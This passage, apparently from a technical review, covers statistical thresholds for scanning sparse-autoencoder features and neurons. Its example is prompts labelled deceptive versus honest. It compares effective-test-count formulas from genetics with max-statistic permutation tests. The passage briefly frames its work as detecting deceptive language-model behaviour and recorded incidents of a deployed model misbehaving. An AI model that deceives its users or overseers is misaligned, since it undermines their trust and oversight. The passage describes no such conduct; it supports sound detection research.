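*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes splitting from absorption, in which a general feature does not fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not fire on "short" if that word has its own feature. Absorption turns a positive correlation into a slightly negative one. Suppose a general concept is present in 10% of prompts and a more specific one in half of those. Features that tracked the two concepts perfectly would have a correlation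 of 0.69. If the specific feature absorbs all of its cases, the two never fire together and the correlation becomes −0.05. This barely changes the count, because even a pair correlated at 0.69 counts as about 1.95 tests.

The same review describes the opposite problem, called hedging, in narrow dictionaries. A single feature mixes several correlated concepts because the dictionary has too few features to separate them. Scanning a narrow dictionary means correcting for fewer tests, but a find is weaker evidence of which concept the behaviour involves.

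### Similar directions are not correlated tests

Many papers measure redundancy by comparing features' directions (their decoder vectors) instead of their firing. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) reports the share of features whose direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another feature's. *C²R* (2026) uses the same kind of similarity to decide which features an SAE should merge during training. Comparing directions makes sense for designing dictionaries, but two features with nearly the same direction can fire on different texts.

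In a study of more than 600 SAEs, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that 21.5% of feature pairs with similar directions fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly at positions where the other also fired.

In one of Zhang and Wang's examples, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "their". The cosine between their directions is 0.74. The features fired 316 and 57 times but only seven times together, a correlation of about 0.05. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations, the effects on its output were almost the same, with a cosine of 0.94. Because the features rarely fire together, a scan should count them as two tests, even though they are nearly interchangeable for steering.

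A feature that fires only where a broader one does isn't necessarily highly correlated with it either. If the narrower feature is rare, their correlation is roughly the square root of the ratio of their firing rates. To reach 0.9, the narrower feature would have to fire at 81% of the broader one's positions.

Features with more similar directions can even be less likely to fire together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced an SAE that picks its features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. In tests on vision models, its directions overlapped more than those of standard SAEs across the whole dictionary, but less among features that fired together.

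Bhalla and colleagues study joint firing with the Ising model, a model from physics that separates direct links between features from indirect ones. If A fires with B, and B with C, the model can attribute the correlation between A and C to B. This helps find groups of features that represent one quantity. But a threshold depends on the total correlation, because A and C tend to produce false positives together whether their link is direct or indirect.

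The correlation must also be measured between the values that enter the test. A feature that fires on "the" and one that fires on "their" seldom fire on the same token, but most long conversations contain both words. If a scan keeps each feature's largest activation per conversation, features that look unrelated across tokens may be correlated across conversations. Token-level measurements can therefore underestimate how much correlation lowers the count of tests.

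The right correlations are easy to compute from the scan's own prompts, since 16,384 features have only 134 million pairs. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) warns that a correlation may be spurious if two features fire together fewer than about ten times. That is a good reason not to interpret the pair, but it doesn't matter for the threshold. If two features fire on the same three prompts with similar strength and nowhere else, they get nearly the same statistic however the labels are assigned, even if they would never fire together again. Formulas based on the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are meant to reduce these correlations to a single count.

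### Redundant neurons

Reports of redundancy among neurons suggest a larger reduction in the test count. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) grouped neurons whose activations correlated strongly across words. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) summarises the result as 85% of neurons being redundant. If only 15% of 16,384 tests remained, the one-sided threshold would be 4.10.

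But the redundant share depends on how strong a correlation the clustering requires, and neurons correlated at 0.7 still count as nearly separate tests at a strict threshold. The study also used the absolute correlation, so a neuron and its mirror image count as redundant. Such pairs produce false positives together in a two-sided scan, but they can't both pass the threshold in a one-sided scan, so they don't lower the count of tests there.

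*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found many neurons that seem to have the same function, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. The researchers compared the neurons' weights and found very few literal duplicates.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran 10 million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, found the neurons that most influenced each predicted word, and grouped those that were often influential on the same prompts. In one group, six neurons in six different layers work together after "an" to promote words that start with a vowel. Removing any one does almost no damage, but removing several disrupts the prediction.

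These neurons could well pass together in a scan of the whole model. A scan of one layer would contain only one of the six, so the group would not lower that scan's effective count of tests. Shilov and colleagues' method also measures influence on the next word, and two neurons can influence the same word without having highly correlated activations.

### Features that fire too rarely to pass

In 1990 Robert Tarone pointed out that some tests can't produce a false positive because their smallest possible p-value is above the threshold. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) explains that such tests add nothing to the FWER, so a Bonferroni correction can leave them out of the count.

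Take a scan of 300 prompts, half deceptive and half honest, that records only whether each feature fired. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the labels have nothing to do with the feature. For a feature that fires on $x$ prompts, the most extreme result in a one-sided test is that all $x$ are deceptive. *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) gives the general formula for its probability, which here is

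$$p_{\min}(x) = \binom{150}{x}\Big/\binom{300}{x}$$

The smallest possible p-value is 4.7 in a million for a feature that fires on 17 prompts and 2.2 in a million for one that fires on 18. The Bonferroni level for 16,384 tests is 3.05 in a million, so a feature can pass only if it fires on at least 18 prompts. A feature that fires on exactly 18 passes only if all of them are deceptive, and one that fires on 30 passes if at least 27 are. A two-sided test doubles the smallest p-value and raises the minimum to 19 prompts. In a scan of 40 prompts, the one-sided minimum is 14, more than a third of the set.

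Leaving out the features below the minimum makes the level less strict, which allows some of them back in. Tarone's procedure therefore finds the smallest whole number $k$ for which at most $k$ features can reach a p-value of $\alpha/k$, and tests those features at that level. The expected number of false finds is then at most $k \times \alpha/k = \alpha$. The procedure chooses $k$ from the number of prompts on which each feature fires, not from which prompts they are, so the choice doesn't use the evidence being tested.

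Rare firing can greatly reduce the count of tests for SAEs. In the SAE that Li and colleagues studied, about 41 of 16,000 features fire on an average token. If a scan of a similar SAE reads one token from each of the 300 prompts, such as the last token before the answer, it records about 12,300 firings in total. At most 683 features can fire on 18 or more prompts, the minimum for passing the Bonferroni level, so at least 95% of the dictionary can't pass it. At most 878 features can fire on 14 or more prompts, the minimum for a level of $0.05/878$. Tarone's $k$ is therefore at most 878, and the threshold falls from 4.52 to the equivalent of 3.86 or lower.

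The features left out could not have reached significance under Bonferroni either, so ignoring them loses no significant results. The test count falls by less if the scan takes each feature's largest activation over a whole conversation, because far more features will then fire at least once in many of the prompts.

Krummenauer and Hommel, in *Improvements and Modifications of Tarone's Multiple Test Procedure for Discrete Data*, note that allowing a higher error rate in Tarone's method can remove a finding. Suppose one test can reach very small p-values and another can't go below 0.045. At an allowed FWER of 4%, only the first test counts, and a p-value of 0.03 passes. At 5%, the second test's lowest possible p-value is within the allowed rate, so the level is halved to 0.025 and the same p-value of 0.03 fails. This shouldn't matter much in a scan of hundreds of features, where one more feature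 hardly changes the level.

The limit on rare features also applies when a scan uses activation strength. SAE activations can't be negative, so the largest possible difference in means still occurs when every prompt on which the feature fires has the same label. Randomly assigned labels produce this outcome with probability $p_{\min}(x)$, as before. A normal approximation can wrongly give a rare feature a p-value much smaller than $p_{\min}(x)$.

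Shilov and colleagues' graph shows how large the error can be. They linked two neurons if both were influential on at least five of the same prompts and the z-score of that count was at least 8. For a normal statistic, a z-score of 8 has a one-sided p-value below one in a trillion. But if 0.34 joint appearances are expected by chance, and the z-score's denominator is the square root of that number, five appearances are enough for a z-score of 8. The probability of five or more is then about 1 in 35,000. The graph covers about 430,000 neurons, or 92 billion possible pairs, so some links may be accidental. Such links do little harm to the main findings, because Shilov and colleagues tested the resulting groups on separate prompts by disabling neurons.

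Tarone's correction still does not account for correlation among the remaining tests. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) uses permutation to account for this correlation.

### What a smaller count is worth

A lower threshold makes real features easier to find, and so do more prompts. If a feature's expected statistic is $\mu$, it passes with a probability of 80% when $\mu = u + 0.84$. Since $\mu$ grows with the square root of the number of prompts, the two gains are easy to compare:

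| Effective tests | One-sided threshold | Extra prompts for the same gain under Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4.52 | – |
| 8,192 | 4.37 | 6% |
| 1,638 | 4.01 | 22% |
| 878 | 3.86 | 30% |
| 164 | 3.43 | 58% |

Reducing the count tenfold thus helps as much as adding about 67 prompts to a scan of 300. For a feature whose expected statistic is exactly 4.52, it raises the chance of detection from 50% to 70%. Halving the count, which would require every feature to have an exact copy, helps only as much as adding 17 or 18 prompts. When prompts are easy to generate, adding more is usually simpler. A good estimate of the count matters most when prompts are scarce, as with recorded incidents of a deployed model misbehaving.

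## Estimating the count from a correlation matrix

Geneticists have worked on this problem for longer than people who scan features. A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of markers, places where people's DNA differs by a single letter, for a link with a disease. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring markers tend to be inherited together and their tests are correlated. Shuffling the disease labels gives an accurate threshold, but it used to be slow. In *Rapid and Accurate Multiple Testing Correction and Power Estimation*, Han, Kang and Eskin (2009) estimated that a million shuffles for 500,000 markers and 5,000 people would take up to four years of processor time.

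Several groups therefore looked for a formula that gives $M_{\text{eff}}$ directly from the markers' correlation matrix. These formulas aren't specific to DNA, so they can also be applied to neurons and features. But they give widely different counts, and most of them fail when there are more features than prompts.

### Four formulas

As *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* notes, the formulas all start with a principal component analysis. This replaces the $M$ standardised features with $M$ uncorrelated combinations of them, called components. The variance of each component is an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the correlation matrix, and the eigenvalues add up to $M$. Every eigenvalue is 1 if the features are uncorrelated, whereas one eigenvalue is $M$ and the rest are 0 if the features are identical.

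James Cheverud proposed the first formula in 2001, and Dale Nyholt adapted it in 2004. The variance of the eigenvalues is 0 for uncorrelated features and $M$ for identical ones, so they drew a straight line between the two cases:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = 1 + (M-1)\left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\lambda)}{M}\right)$$

*Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* (Bishop, 2023) applies the formula to a clinical trial with six outcome measures. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the first eigenvalue is 5, the other five are each 0.2, and the formula gives 2.8 tests. That is a good estimate, since a direct calculation for one-sided tests at the 5% level gives about 3.

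The formula does much worse when the features form many separate groups. The squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the squared correlations in the matrix, so $\text{Var}(\lambda)/M$ is the average squared correlation between two different features. In a large dictionary nearly all pairs are unrelated, so this average is close to zero even if every feature has several near-copies.

Li and Ji (2005) treated each eigenvalue separately. Their reasoning was that a group of identical tests produces one large eigenvalue and should count once, while a fractional part stands for a partly independent test:

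$$M_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \big[\,I(\lambda_i \ge 1) + (\lambda_i - \lfloor \lambda_i \rfloor)\,\big]$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\lfloor \lambda_i \rfloor$ is the eigenvalue rounded down. An eigenvalue of 3.4 therefore counts as 1.4 tests, and one of 0.4 counts as 0.4.

Gao and colleagues (2008) asked how many components are needed to reproduce nearly all the variation in the data. Their method, simpleM, sorts the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and takes the smallest number $x$ for which

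$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{x}\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda_i} > 0.995$$

The cutoff of 99.5% is a recommendation, and users can change it.

The newest of the four comes from Galwey (2009), in *A new measure of the effective number of tests*, as a refinement of Nyholt's:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this estimate is exactly $k$. Otherwise, small eigenvalues add to the count, but less than large ones.

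### One example, four answers

Suppose 1,000 features form 100 independent blocks of ten, with a correlation of 0.9 between any two features in the same block. Each block has one eigenvalue of $1 + 9 \times 0.9 = 9.1$ and nine of 0.1, so the whole correlation matrix has 100 eigenvalues of 9.1 and 900 of 0.1.

Nyholt's formula gives 993 because 99% of pairs lie in different blocks, which makes the average squared correlation only 0.0073. Li and Ji's formula gives $100 \times 1.1 + 900 \times 0.1 = 200$. The 100 large eigenvalues account for 910 of the total variance of 1,000, so Gao's rule needs about 850 of the small ones to reach 995 and gives a count of 950. Galwey's formula gives $(301.7 + 284.6)^2/1{,}000 = 344$.

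The correct count can be calculated here because each block's largest statistic depends on one shared normal variable and ten independent ones. Integrating over the shared variable gives the probability that a block contains a false find. At a family-wise error rate of 5%, the 1,000 features are equivalent to about 415 independent tests.

| Method | Estimated number of tests | One-sided threshold | Actual FWER |
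|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1,000 | 3.89 | 2.2% |
| Nyholt | 993 | 3.89 | 2.2% |
| Gao | 950 | 3.88 | 2.3% |
| Direct integration | 415 | 3.67 | 5.0% |
| Galwey | 344 | 3.62 | 5.8% |
| Li and Ji | 200 | 3.48 | 9.4% |

Nyholt's and Gao's estimates make the threshold too strict and gain almost nothing over Bonferroni. Galwey's makes it slightly too lax, and Li and Ji's nearly doubles the error rate.

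Some of these estimates depend on details unrelated to false positives. Gao's estimate is very sensitive to the cutoff. A cutoff of 95% instead of 99.5% would give about 500 tests, and 91% about 100. Li and Ji's estimate jumps whenever an eigenvalue passes a whole number. In this example, it drops from 300 to 200 as the correlation within blocks rises past 0.889, then stays at 200 until the features are exact copies. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 600, although the effective number of tests is above 900.

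Galwey's formula is less accurate when groups differ in size. Suppose a dictionary has 100 exact copies of one feature and 100 unrelated features, which makes 101 distinct tests. The eigenvalues are 100 (once), 1 (100 times) and 0 (99 times), so the formula gives $(10 + 100)^2/200 = 60.5$. SAE features seldom come in groups of equal size, so this error is likely to matter.

The eigenvalues describe how variance is spread over directions, but the correct threshold depends on how often features pass it together. At a threshold of 3.67, one of two features with a correlation of 0.9 still often passes without the other. The true effective test count also changes with the threshold, so no formula that uses only the eigenvalues can be right at every error level.

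### When features outnumber prompts

Estimating the correlations from a small set of prompts causes a more serious problem. After centering, the activations from 300 prompts span at most 299 dimensions, so the correlation matrix has a rank (number of non-zero eigenvalues) of at most 299, however many features there are.

Gao's rule counts eigenvalues, so it can't give more than 299. Galwey's formula has the same limit, since it reaches its maximum when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. Li and Ji's method counts each non-zero eigenvalue as less than two tests, so its total stays below 598.

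Suppose an SAE has 24,576 features, 32 times the width of GPT-2 small, and their tests are close to independent. Correcting for 299 tests sets the level for each feature at $0.05/299 = 0.000167$. A scan of pure noise would then produce $24{,}576 \times 0.000167 \approx 4.1$ false finds on average. The chance of at least one would be about 98%, but the researcher would report it as 5%. Correcting for 598 tests would still give an FWER of 87%. Keeping the FWER at 5% requires a threshold of 4.61, instead of the 3.59 used for 299 tests.

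Nyholt's formula avoids this failure because it depends on the average squared correlation. Unrelated features have an average squared correlation of about 1/299 by chance, which gives 24,494 tests. But the formula hardly responds to near-copies, so it is safe here mainly because its count stays close to the Bonferroni count.

A test can produce a false positive of its own even when other tests determine its result. This weakens the argument geneticists use to justify component counts, that a few informative markers can predict the rest. Suppose two features have independent statistics and a third has a statistic equal to their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The first two statistics determine the third, so the correlation matrix has rank 2. If the first two are both 3.5, the third is 4.95, and only the third passes a threshold of 4.5. At that threshold, the three features count as about 2.9 tests.

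The same thing happens on a larger scale in 299 dimensions, where 24,576 directions can all be nearly at right angles, with typical correlations of about 0.06. Correlations that small have almost no effect on how often features pass together.

### Working in windows

Genetic studies also often have more markers than people, but the order of markers along a chromosome partly solves the problem. Distant markers are almost uncorrelated, so researchers can cut the genome into windows, estimate a count for each one, and add the counts. The rank limit then applies to each window separately, and it has no effect if the window has fewer markers than the study has people.

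Serikzhan, Abilova and colleagues (2026) used larger windows in *Genetic Susceptibility Within the Immune System Beyond Conventional Risk Factors*, which compared 84 people who had tuberculosis with 80 who did not. They applied simpleM to 180,388 markers in overlapping windows of 2,000, with a new window starting every 1,500 markers. With 164 people, each window can have at most 163 non-zero eigenvalues, so the total could hardly have exceeded about 20,000, even if every marker had been independent. The estimate was 16,319, so the number of people probably affected it at least as much as the markers' correlations did.

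With that count, the corrected p-value for their strongest marker (p = 0.000024) would be 0.33, while their permutation test gave 0.656. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the permutation test used the best of several genetic models for each marker and didn't adjust for sex and ancestry. The difference doesn't change the study's conclusion, since no marker passed even the lenient threshold.

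Features can't be divided by position along a chromosome, as genetic variants can, but a researcher could cluster them by correlation into groups that each have fewer features than there are prompts, then add up the groups' counts. This ignores correlations between groups, which usually makes the total too high and the correction conservative. Each group's count still comes from one of the formulas above and has the same errors.

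Comparing the eigenvalues with those of shuffled data also avoids the rank limit. Millstein and Kawaguchi's R function *meff.jm* subtracts from $M$ the total amount by which the largest observed eigenvalues exceed the shuffled ones. For independent features the two sets are about equal, so the estimate stays close to $M$ even with few prompts. In the block example, however, the 100 large eigenvalues each exceed 1 by 8.1, so with plenty of data the estimate would be $1{,}000 - 810 = 190$, which is even laxer than Li and Ji's.

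### Comparisons with permutation in genetics

The most useful check of these methods in genetics compares the error rate each one claims with the rate in shuffled data. Johnson, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)*, did this for 700,078 markers in 1,514 people from an AIDS study. They shuffled the labels 10,000 times, recorded the smallest p-value each time, and used those minima to find the actual FWER of each threshold. Dividing 0.05 by the level per test gives the number of tests that each method implies:

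| Method | Level per test (× 10⁻⁸) | Implied number of tests | Actual FWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 7.1 | 700,000 | 4.6% |
| Permutation | 7.6 | 658,000 | 5.0% |
| simpleM | 8.2 | 610,000 | 5.3% |
| SLIDE | 10.9 | 459,000 | 6.8% |
| Blocks of correlated markers | 27.2–37.1 | 135,000–184,000 | 15–20% |

SimpleM came very close to permutation, but Bonferroni was already nearly right, so there was little to gain. SLIDE is a simulation method by Han and colleagues. The last row comes from three algorithms that divide the genome into blocks of markers inherited together. Counting each block as one test tripled or quadrupled the error rate. Counting each group of co-activating features as one test could inflate the error rate in the same way.

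The simpleM result seems inconsistent with the regions that Johnson and colleagues describe. Regions of about 5,000 markers would number about 140, each with at most 1,513 non-zero eigenvalues. That limits the total to about 212,000, far below the 610,000 that their threshold implies. They followed example code from the method's developers, which probably split each region into smaller blocks. The good agreement is therefore evidence for simpleM on small blocks, where the rank limit doesn't apply.

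They also repeated the analysis on a balanced subset of 518 people. The permutation level rose to 14 × 10⁻⁸, equivalent to about 357,000 tests, while simpleM's level hardly changed. Rare markers are a likely reason, because with fewer people, more of these markers cannot reach a tiny p-value, just as features that fire on few prompts cannot. The correlation matrix contains no information about this limit.

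Gao, Becker and colleagues (2010), in *Avoiding the high bonferroni penalty in genome-wide association studies*, compared several $M_{\text{eff}}$ methods against 10,000 shuffles of two genome-wide datasets and found that simpleM came closest to the shuffled results. Some of these researchers had developed simpleM, but their finding is consistent with that of Johnson and colleagues.

The worst recorded failure involves a different eigenvalue formula, which Patterson and colleagues devised to detect population structure. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of Significance Thresholds for Genomewide Association Scans*, applied it to 359,491 markers from 2,989 British volunteers in two groups. The formula gave an effective count of 33,279 tests, while permutation gave 227,838. A threshold set for 33,279 tests would have had an FWER of about 29%.

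In a large sample, Patterson's formula is approximately $M^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which would give 121 tests in the block example, under a third of the correct number. The formula corrects for the limited number of people, so the rank limit doesn't explain the low estimate. Squaring the eigenvalues gives a lot of weight to a few strong groups of markers, which is useful for detecting population structure but not for counting tests.

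Evidence for the remaining formulas is more favourable but narrower. Galwey tested 84,975 markers in 2,000 genes and found that the corrected p-values for the genes correlated at 0.990 with those from permutation. This shows that the formula ranks genes well, but it is weak evidence that the error rate is right, because an estimate that was always 30% too low could have the same correlation. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* reports that Li and Ji's formula agreed well with simulations for tests that pool the variants in a window. The formula's large error in the block example therefore needn't occur with every pattern of correlations, but a researcher can't easily tell which kind of pattern a dictionary has.

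### How genetics arrived at 5 × 10⁻⁸

Most genome-wide studies now skip the calculation and use a fixed level of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. Risch and Merikangas suggested it in 1996, long before anyone could run such a study. They imagined 100,000 genes with five markers each and a one-sided test for each of a marker's two variants. The human genome turned out to have far fewer genes, but later estimates based on real correlations came out close to the same number:

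| Estimate | Independent tests | Level per test |
|---|---|---|
| Risch and Merikangas (1996) | 1,000,000 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| HapMap Consortium (2005) | 900,000 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Dudbridge and Gusnanto | 693,000 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Han and colleagues | 1,069,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| *Independent test assessment using the extreme value distribution theory* | 947,000 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The HapMap Consortium, which catalogued common human variation, ran permutation tests on ten densely mapped regions. It found about 150 independent tests per 500,000 letters of DNA and scaled this up to a genome of three billion letters. Dudbridge and Gusnanto used a sparser map of the whole genome. They permuted the labels with increasing numbers of markers, fitted a curve that levels off, and took its plateau as the count for an infinitely dense map. Han and colleagues ran permutations on a simulated study with 2.7 million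 markers. The most recent estimate in the table used 6.5 million variants from sequenced genomes, but the small number of founding individuals in that dataset strongly influenced the result.

A single threshold works for many genetic studies because people from similar populations have similar correlations between markers. Han and colleagues calculated a threshold from a reference sample of Utah families and applied it to 1,504 British people, for whom the actual FWER was 5.08%.

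Feature scans have no equivalent constant so far. Dictionaries differ in size, and the correlations within a single dictionary change with the prompts. The best analogue would be a threshold for one published SAE and one kind of prompt, calculated from a large unlabelled collection. This threshold would need checking on each new set of prompts, especially templated ones.

### One dominant direction among raw neurons

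Neurons present a different difficulty, because in language models a few of them take extremely large values at a few token positions, often the first (Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*). Attention heads direct attention to these positions when it isn't needed elsewhere. In the middle layers of the ten models the paper studied, the large values cause the first principal component to hold between 70% of the activation variance (in Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (in Qwen-2.5-7B).

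These percentages come from the covariance matrix, which uses the activations in their original units. Applying an $M_{\text{eff}}$ formula to that matrix would badly underestimate the number of tests. Qwen-2.5-7B has 3,584 neurons in the layer, but its first component alone exceeds Gao's 99.5% cutoff, so the estimate would be a single test. Galwey's formula would give fewer than ten. The tests don't depend on a neuron's units, since each statistic divides by the neuron's own standard error.

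The correlation matrix puts all neurons on the same scale, which solves the problem if its only cause is a few neurons with very large variance. Rescaling doesn't help if the same unusual tokens dominate many neurons at once, because those neurons remain highly correlated. The covariance figures don't show how many neurons those tokens dominate.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 4,096 neurons in a layer have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The first eigenvalue is about 3,687 and the rest are 0.1. Nyholt's formula gives 779 tests, Li and Ji's 411, Gao's 3,892 and Galwey's 449. The correct number for a one-sided scan is about 15, because a false positive requires the shared component to be high, and then many neurons pass the threshold together. All four formulas are much too strict here, although two were too lax in the block example.

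As with conversation length, removing the shared component would help more than relying on it for a lower threshold. The shared component makes up 90% of each neuron's noise variance, so removing it would reduce the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 3.2 and make a real difference that is separate from it much easier to detect.

Leaving out the first token position is often a simpler fix. If every prompt begins with the same special token, that token's activations are the same for both labels and carry no information about the behaviour. Delisle and Tan found that leaving it out reduced the first component's share of variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7% afterwards, so researchers need to check the model they are scanning. They should compute the correlations from the same positions and averages they use in the tests.

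Massive activations affect the count much less for SAE features. In Delisle and Tan's dictionaries, between 38 and 106 features, about 1% of those in use, together reconstruct the dominant component. In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 such features fire almost only at the first position. Even if they all counted as one test, the total for a dictionary of 16,384 features would fall by 0.4%.

### Simulating from the correlations

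A researcher who has the correlations can simulate from them instead of using a formula. SLIDE, a method by Han and colleagues, draws random normal statistics with the same correlations as the real ones, records the largest in each draw, and sets the threshold from those maxima. On 5,563 markers from chromosome 22, its corrected p-values differed from permutation p-values by 0.8% on average, compared with 64% for Bonferroni.

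The simulation is easy to run for features. Each statistic is approximately $v_j \cdot \xi$, as in the picture of features on a sphere, so one draw of the noise vector $\xi$ gives a full set of correlated statistics with a single matrix multiplication. For 16,384 features and 300 prompts, 10,000 draws take about 50 billion multiplications, which takes a modern processor seconds. The rank limit is not a problem, because the simulation counts how often features actually pass.

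The weak point is the normal approximation. Han and colleagues found that even with thousands of people, it overstated how often rare markers reach extreme values. An earlier simulation method that didn't correct for this had an average error of 19%, which fell to 3.5% when they removed the rare markers. SAE features are often rarer than those markers, and scans usually have far fewer prompts than the study had people, so the error could be larger. Shuffling the actual labels instead of drawing normal noise avoids the approximation.

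## Setting the threshold by shuffling labels or resampling prompts

If a feature is unrelated to deception, its activations don't depend on which prompts are labeled "deceptive". A researcher can therefore shuffle the labels, rerun the scan, and see how high the top statistic gets by chance. This method doesn't require a map of the features or an estimate of their effective number. Westfall and Young built a general correction for multiple testing on this idea in 1993. Holmes and colleagues brought permutation testing to brain imaging in 1996, as the primer *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) recounts.

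### The max-statistic permutation test

For a scan of 16,384 features on 300 prompts, the test works like this:

1. Compute every feature's statistic with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels across the prompts and leave the activations alone. Compute every feature's statistic again and record only the largest.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times in all. Add the largest statistic under the real labels, which makes 1,000 maxima.
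4. For an FWER of 5%, take the 51st largest maximum as the threshold. Every feature whose real statistic exceeds it is a find.

With $N$ labelings in total, the general rule in *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling* sets the threshold at the maximum ranked $\lfloor \alpha N \rfloor + 1$ from the top. A feature's corrected p-value is the share of maxima at least as large as its own statistic. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) point out in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* that the real labeling belongs among the $N$, so the p-value can't fall below $1/N$.

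If no feature is related to the behaviour, the real labels are just one more shuffle, and their maximum is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore lands in the top 50 in 5% of scans, which gives the error rate. This argument doesn't require the features to be independent. *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains that independence is needed to calculate the distribution of the maximum by multiplying probabilities, but not to obtain it by permutation.

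Correlations survive the shuffle because each prompt keeps its whole row of activations. If two features fire on the same prompts, their statistics rise and fall together in every shuffle, so including both raises the maximum little more than including one. The test also automatically applies Tarone's correction for rare features. A feature that fires with equal strength on ten of the 300 prompts can't reach a statistic above 3.3 under any balanced labelling, so it never produces a maximum near the thresholds of a large scan.

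*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) proves that, as the number of tests grows, no other single-threshold method can gain power over the permutation procedure without exceeding the allowed FWER, unless it assumes more about the dependence. The proof assumes that the tests fall into many independent blocks, that few tests have real effects, and that the largest block is small compared with the square root of the number of blocks.

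In their extreme example, $B$ blocks each contain identical tests, and the ideal level per test is the Šidák level for $B$ tests. The permutation test approaches this level even when $B$ is unknown. With the quadruplicate features, it would give the correct threshold of 4.21 without anyone identifying the copies. An influence that all features share, such as conversation length, violates the block assumption. The test still controls the FWER, but the optimality theorem no longer applies.

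### Reading an effective count off the threshold

$M_{\text{eff}}$ can be calculated from the threshold afterwards. Suppose 1,000 labelings give a one-sided threshold of 4.30. A single normal statistic exceeds this with probability 0.0000085, so by definition $M_{\text{eff}}$ is about 6,000 tests.

The shuffles also show why the count is lower than 16,384. If every statistic were normal, 1,000 shuffles would contain about 140 statistics above 4.30, regardless of how the features were correlated. If the 50 shuffles that exceed the threshold contain about 140 such statistics, or 2.8 each, correlation accounts for the whole reduction, because false finds come in clumps of about three. If they contain only 55, false finds rarely clump, and most of the reduction comes from features that pass less often than a normal statistic would, probably because they fire rarely.

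The implied count is less precise than the threshold. If a threshold has a true FWER of 5%, an average of 50 in 1,000 shuffles will have a maximum above it, with a standard deviation of about 7. The resulting 95% margins are about 0.06 for the threshold and about 27% for the count. With 10,000 shuffles, the margin for the count falls to 9%.

With few prompts, the conversion from threshold to effective test count should use the t-distribution. For normal data with ten prompts on each side, 16,384 independent features need a t-threshold of about 6.3. The normal formula would convert that threshold to more than 300 million tests.

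### The computing cost

The researcher runs the model and the SAE on the prompts only once. Winkler and colleagues note that rearranging the labels is equivalent to rearranging the data and much less work. Multiplying a 1,000 × 300 matrix of labelings by a 300 × 16,384 matrix of activations gives every group difference in every shuffle. This takes about 4.9 billion multiplications, well under a second on a modern processor, and produces 16.4 million numbers. Han and colleagues estimated four years for a genome-wide study that involved about half a million times as much arithmetic.

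Standardising the differences adds little computation. If the two groups are the same size, the t-statistic depends only on the correlation between activation and label, and a feature's overall spread is the same in every shuffle. Even for the 2.1 million features that Wang and colleagues scanned in GPT-4o, 1,000 shuffles of 300 prompts would take 630 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor completes in seconds. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* (Winkler et al., 2016) discusses shortcuts for when shuffling is slow, including using only a few shuffles, but a feature scan rarely needs them.

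Using the maximum also takes fewer shuffles than computing a separate permutation p-value for each feature and applying Bonferroni. A permutation p-value can't be smaller than one divided by the number of labelings, and the Bonferroni level here is 3.05 in a million, so no feature could pass Bonferroni with fewer than 327,680 labelings.

### The step-down form

A second pass over the same shuffles can find a few more features. The researcher removes the features that passed, takes new maxima over the remaining ones, and sets a new threshold, repeating until nothing new passes. *Integration Analysis of Three Omics Data Using Penalized Regression Methods*, a study of bladder cancer, describes an efficient version. It ranks the tests by their statistics on the unshuffled data. For each test, it then takes the maximum in each shuffle over that test and all those ranked below it. One set of shuffles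 therefore gives a corrected p-value for every test.

*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) explains why repeated testing doesn't raise the error rate. When the procedure has removed every real feature and no unrelated one, the threshold comes from the unrelated features alone, so the chance that any of them passes is 5%. All earlier thresholds were at least as high, because their maxima covered more features. If no unrelated feature passes at this point, none could have passed earlier.

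This argument requires the unrelated features to behave the same whether or not other features have real effects, a condition called subset pivotality. Meinshausen and colleagues show that this condition holds in their setting when each test uses only the labels and its own feature's data, as in an ordinary scan.

The second pass lowers the threshold very little in a large dictionary. Removing 100 features that have already passed from a set of 16,384 similar ones lowers it by about 0.001. The second pass helps more when a few very noisy features produce most of the maxima and some of them have already passed.

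### What the labels can be shuffled across

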